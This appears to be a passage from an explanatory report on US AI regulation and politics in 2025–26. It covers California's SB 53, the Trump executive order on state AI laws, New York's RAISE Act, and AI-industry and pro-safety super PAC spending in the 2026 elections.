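The thresholds can also change. According to AGORA's text of the act, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt the updates, and it raised the revenue threshold during the drafting. The computing threshold is a better reason for concern because it stays at 10^26 operations while computing gets cheaper, so it will reach smaller companies over time unless the state raises it.

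Finally, public alarm about AI is useful to a company known for safety. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But he also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried and still thought the company benefited from presenting safety as a problem it could solve. Albergotti's judgement counts against the charge of "fear-mongering", which implies that Clark did not believe what he wrote. It does not answer the charge of capture, because people can sincerely support a rule that helps their employer. The better test of capture is who bears the cost of the rule.

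### What SB 53 asks of a startup with $50 million in revenue

A startup that trains no frontier model and builds its product on Claude or ChatGPT has no duties under SB 53, and it would still have none if ten other states copied the act word for word. Its supplier might pass on some compliance costs through higher prices, but these would be tiny because the supplier spreads them over billions of dollars in revenue, which is the same reasoning the capture argument relies on.

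Now suppose the startup trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A high-end AI chip of 2025 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training and rents for about $2 an hour. The training run would take around 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, nearly three times the startup's annual revenue. Few startups could raise that much for a single model.

One that did would become a "frontier developer" with the act's lighter duties, which it could meet without a compliance department. It would mainly have to publish short transparency reports and report incidents. If it redacted anything in its published documents, it would have to explain why and keep the full version for five years.

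The startup's greatest legal risk would come from its own staff. An employee who works on safety risks and suffers retaliation for reporting a serious danger can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. If it loses, the court can make it pay the employee's legal fees. The duties and penalties reserved for large developers still wouldn't apply to the startup unless a larger company controlled it, in which case the parent's revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold.

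Amodei therefore described the exemption incorrectly. Revenue below $500 million exempts a company from the framework and the penalty, but not from the rest of the act. Very few companies below that threshold are still covered by the act, so the error hardly matters for startups. But Anthropic had helped design the exemption, and its chief executive should have described it correctly in a statement meant to set the record straight.

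Sacks's charge is less convincing. The burden of SB 53 falls on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so if the act gives Anthropic any advantage, it is over firms like OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a wave of state laws is also weak. Scott Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models since 2024, and the only state law that Trump's order later singled out was a 2024 Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with the dangers Clark wrote about. Krishnan had a better point, since a California law on frontier developers does work much like a national one when most of the leading companies are based there. But that conflicts with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a single state setting the rule for everyone is close to the uniformity the industry wanted.

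### The same test for Sacks and the investors

Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as having "extensive AI and crypto investments" and accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry. The group is a harsh critic of the administration, but the conflict of interest exists regardless of its opinion, because people who invest in AI companies tend to gain when those companies face fewer rules. Companies that sell safety also have a financial interest in the debate, since they tend to gain when people worry.

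The test also applies to Andreessen Horowitz, which had put $25 million into Leading the Future by the time of its launch. Startup investors have good reason to fear fixed compliance costs, but SB 53 costs an ordinary startup nothing, so protecting startups cannot explain opposition to that act in particular. The investors were more likely worried about what states would pass next, or about companies they hoped would outgrow the exemption. Those concerns are legitimate, but they differ from the harm that Sacks said was already happening.

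Neither man's financial interests prove bad faith. If Clark's salary discredits his essay, then Sacks's reply is discredited by his investments too, so the argument has to be about what the laws require.

### The executive order of December 2025

In November, Republican leaders in the House explored adding preemption to the annual defence bill, with Trump's encouragement. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Trump then acted alone. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". It gives these instructions:

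| Who acts | What the order directs | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and pick out some for the task force | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny states on that list some leftover money from a federal broadband programme | 11 March 2026 |
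| All agencies | Consider giving certain grants only to states that do not pass or enforce such laws | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful output | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Start considering a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list |
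| Sacks and the president's science adviser | Draft a preemption law for Congress | None |

The order made Sacks a joint author of the draft law and required officials to consult him on every other item except the broadband money. It said the draft law should not preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or the government's own use of AI. That exemption applies only to the proposal to Congress, so it does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

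Parts of the order closely fit SB 53, though it does not name the act. Commerce's list had to include laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A federal disclosure standard would cover the same subject.

The order could not cancel a state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that before a state law can be blocked, Commerce has to refer it, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to issue an injunction. Until then, companies must keep obeying it. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order partly supports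 his argument, since it calls on Congress to pass a statute and describes its own measures as a stopgap.

### What came of it by December 2026

The Attorney General created the task force on time, in a Justice Department memo dated 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department first acted against a state AI law on 24 April, when it moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department did not respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work under the order.

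The Justice Department argued narrowly that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. No court ruled on it. On 14 May, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying people, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, though it is hard to say by how much, and so helped the administration get much of what it wanted from Colorado without a court victory.

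The other measures moved slowly. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FTC missed its deadline by almost four months, and on 1 July it voted only to seek comments on a draft. The draft claims that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

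In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks, a requirement the 2025 moratorium lacked, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group still thought the draft did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

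The pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and similar laws. But on 19 November, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan published a revised outline based on "floor preemption", in which federal rules would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force. This would do little for a company that wants a single set of rules, and someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter. By the end of November 2026, after a year of effort, no statute preempted state AI laws and no court had ruled against a state AI law.

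### Sacks and Anthropic in 2026

Amodei spent 4 December 2025 in Washington, meeting administration officials and senators from both parties. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, presented the trip as an attempt to repair strained relations and cited Sacks's October accusation as background. Sacks left his White House post in March 2026, when his time as a special government employee ran out, Reuters reported. He became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, whose members include Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Daily Signal. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. In September Sacks told Anthropic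 and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they wished, and to stop asking for a government approval process and for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for regulation, was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. If Sacks described the companies' requests fairly, the capture argument had become stronger since 2025, because requiring newcomers to get approval can keep them out of a market in a way that requiring them to publish documents cannot.

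## Pro-safety political groups and the elections of 2026

In November 2025, while House Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defence bill, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as the first politician it would try to defeat. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was running for Congress in Manhattan. He had co-authored the RAISE Act, New York's bill on the safety of advanced AI models.

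### The RAISE Act and the choice of Bores

The RAISE Act resembled SB 53 in outline but carried much larger penalties. According to Particle's *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*, the version the legislature passed required large developers to keep and follow safety plans and to disclose critical incidents. Violations could cost them up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. Bores said he had sent a first draft to "all of the major developers" in August 2024 and asked for another round of comments that December, Newsio (2025) reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future targeted Bores, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

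The heads of Leading the Future called the bill "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores, a former computer engineer, replied that if the group was scared of regulators who understood its business, its members were "telling on themselves", Common Dreams reported. He also used the attack to raise money.

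Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the group had misjudged its target, since Bores was far from leading a crowded field. But the Fairshake method is meant mostly to influence the politicians who are watching. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, later described the intended message as a warning not to push for AI regulation without the industry's input. If Bores had asked every major developer for comments, he was an odd choice of target for that warning.

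### Public First

Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, founded Public First in response. danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* quotes the launch release, in which Stewart called for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". Carson spoke of risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity. The network copied its opponent's structure. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, works with three super PACs: Defending Our Values (for Republicans), Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), and Public First itself, which registered on 12 December 2025, according to Citation Needed.

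danieleth argued that the new group could help its cause without matching Leading the Future's money. A fight between two rich super PACs makes news, and once voters care more about an issue, politicians have more reason to follow voters than donors. The argument depends on how much voters come to care. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cited a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue and still ranked only 29th out of 39.

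Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, including $20 million raised in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so at least $60 million came from other donors, whom the group does not have to name.

### What Anthropic gave, and on what terms

Anthropic has announced two gifts to Public First Action, and its chief executive made a separate one to the super PAC:

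| Date | Donor and recipient | Amount | Use in elections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic to Public First Action | $20 million | No restriction announced at the time; Anthropic later said there was one |
| May 2026 | Dario Amodei to the Public First super PAC | $1 million | Allowed |
| 21 July 2026 | Anthropic to Public First Action | $20 million | Not allowed in any federal, state or local candidate election |

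In the February announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the group would support transparency rules, export controls on chips and targeted regulation of the most immediate dangers, and would oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. It also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. Many readers took the donation for campaign money, and Bloomberg Government described it that way in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

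Anthropic corrected it only in the spring, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. A spokesperson then said the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. In July, Anthropic (2026) said the restriction also covered state and local races and applied to both gifts. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department gave it a strong legal reason to keep its money out of federal races.

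The restriction did not prevent groups described as "Anthropic-linked" from spending large sums on elections. Public First Action had tens of millions of dollars from other donors, and federal filings show that it had passed $2.65 million to its Democratic super PAC by the end of February. The super PACs could also raise money directly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) explained that Amodei's $1 million went to one of them and could be used in campaigns. Citation Needed's description of the Public First super PAC as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic is therefore hard to reconcile with the company's account, unless it refers to the whole network.

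Still, a restricted gift can help a group fight elections. If Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can save its other donors' money for candidates. Under tax rules, a 501(c)(4) may not make electoral politics its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that politics must stay below half of its spending. Each dollar spent on education therefore also allows the group to spend almost a dollar more of other donors' money on elections.

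Campaigning can be hard to distinguish from education. Transformer described a Public First Action advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement may count as education because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

Anthropic's statement that its money cannot go to candidate elections is consistent with the public record, though the evidence for the restriction is the company's own word. Its silence is harder to defend, because for about two months it let newspapers report that it was funding a campaign against Leading the Future. Transformer judged that the ambiguity probably helped Public First by making it look like a serious opponent and attracting other donors. The site also feared that the group would turn out to be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money. That did not happen. According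 to a later Transformer count cited by Rogelberg, pro-safety super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, compared with $22 million from Leading the Future and its allies.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, when Public First's Democratic arm spent its first $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Most of the attack money paid for an advertisement about Bores's past work at Palantir, a data company co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, a supporter of Leading the Future. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work on immigration enforcement.

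Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported a poll by Public First Action that put Bores at 20 per cent, one point ahead of his fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher. A one-point lead in a campaign group's own poll means very little, but it suggests that the early attacks had not put Bores out of contention.

On 23 June, Lasher won with 39.1 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35.0 per cent, according to AInauten. Six days before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, put the spending against Bores at $7.6 million. Later counts range from $8 million to $8.2 million. Figures for spending in his support vary much more, from $6 million to more than $19 million, mainly because they cover different groups and dates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million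 from the two main networks for and against Bores. Subtracting $8.2 million for the spending against him leaves about $13.1 million spent by Public First. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gave a higher figure for Public First's spending.

| Source | Spent for Bores | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal filings, to 12 June | $6.0 million | Public First's Democratic arm only |
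| Brown and colleagues, 17 June | More than $10 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic |
| Sledge, October | About $13.1 million | Public First network, by subtraction |
| Stan, November | About $15 million | Public First network |
| Rogelberg, 26 June | $19 million | All pro-safety super PACs |

The last figure is probably larger because it includes groups outside Public First. For example, Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged $3.5 million of his own money. The gap between Sledge's figure and Stan's is harder to explain, but by either figure, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least $5 million.

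The result is weak evidence that Leading the Future's money defeated Bores, or that Public First's larger sum in his support was ineffective, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Rogelberg reported that Lasher pledged to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores, and Hochul, who had signed the RAISE Act, was at Lasher's election-night party. Voters who wanted strict AI laws could therefore choose either man, and opponents of those laws gained nothing by rejecting Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

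The result is also hard to interpret because Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million in support of Lasher, who was expected to win anyway. Bores started well back in the field and finished only four points behind, but nobody can tell how much of his rise came from Public First's advertisements and how much from the publicity of being attacked. Leading the Future also made Palantir a theme of its campaign, so even voters it persuaded may have had no opinion about the RAISE Act.

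Leading the Future kept Bores, the bill's co-author, out of Congress, which may frighten other legislators, as he had warned. But the seat went to someone with similar views, and legislators who studied the race would also have seen that supporters spent at least $13 million defending him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the race would make future candidates shy away from AI safety. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

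### The general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores's race, according to Sledge. They were far more cautious afterwards. Sledge compared federal filings with independent race ratings in late October and found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in the bank.

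Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is the Fairshake method, in which a super PAC gives to safe candidates to make friends who will certainly be in Congress, and can keep the rest of its money as a threat. AI's unpopularity better explains why the groups changed their approach, since they had been willing to fight over close primaries a few months earlier.

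AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed, which Stan cited. That total excludes state elections, in which both sides spent heavily, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

The largest bet on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The sum is more than 5 per cent of the $79 million total, so either some of it was spent after Sledge's count or the ratings he used did not yet class the race as competitive.

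Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, Stan reported, citing a tally by Fortune. Public First's Republicans, who supported AI safeguards, lost along with Leading the Future's. These losses are weak evidence about AI, because Republicans did badly everywhere. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. They won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

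The advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) covers more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, told Utah voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. Another advertisement funded by an AI super PAC promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior".

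Local ballot measures offer better evidence of what voters thought, since voters were answering a direct question. They sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. But people who object to noise and higher electricity bills may have no view on safety frameworks for frontier models.

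### Win rates, and what each side made of the result

Super PACs advertise how many of their candidates won, but a group can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, claimed 86 wins in 93 races in 2026, or about 92 per cent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) divided Fairshake's races by how safe they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite. In competitive races it won 10 out of 18, or 56 per cent, and about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates.

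The same caution applies to Leading the Future, which spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted the crypto and AI groups together. They had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, with $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Those totals reflect crypto more than AI, because the crypto industry had spent by far the most, including $64 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

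Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That claim goes too far, since the Republicans it backed also lost, as did Bores, the candidate it spent the most on. Leading the Future's side did not accept defeat. White remarked that the two industries' statements gave no hint of how much of their money had backed losing candidates, and Landymore (2026) reported in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* that industry insiders did not regard the results as a repudiation. The insiders have a point about the national results, which had many causes, but this does not explain what Leading the Future got for its money. It ended the cycle with just over $20 million left and had lost the competitive autumn race on which it spent the most.

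In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan paraphrased it. The remark suited OpenAI, which was trying to keep its distance from Leading the Future even though OpenAI's president was one of the network's biggest donors.

### Company money and hidden money

Some critics object to both networks. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on political money, argued in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that a tiny group of companies, executives and investors was drowning out everyone else. It counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and key individuals to super PACs and to nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. It called the spending "an open effort to elect candidates" who would advance the donors' policies.

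That description does not fit all of the money. If the total includes both of Anthropic's gifts, $40 million of it came with a ban on use in candidate elections. The Center also named OpenAI among the donors, although the company says it has given nothing to any super PAC and denies funding Leading the Future's nonprofit. Still, more than $140 million remains without Anthropic's $40 million, and the basic objection is still valid, because the public had to follow an argument about AI laws in which people with a financial stake in the outcome paid for much of the advertising on both sides.

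Anthropic replied in its February announcement that good AI policy means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. SB 53 fits that description, but more scrutiny does not by itself rule out regulatory capture. Concern about capture became more pressing in July, when Anthropic said that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should ultimately be able to block dangerous models. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Its donors stand to gain at least as much from light rules as Anthropic does from strict ones.

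The disclosure complaint concerns only Leading the Future. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge reported that it had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. A super PAC has to report whom it pays, but if it pays a corporation that then pays the firms that make and place the advertisements, the public filing may show only the corporation's name. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

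Public First's donors are also only partly disclosed. Amodei's $1 million is on the public record, but voters cannot look up who gave Public First Action the $60 million or more it had raised from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June.
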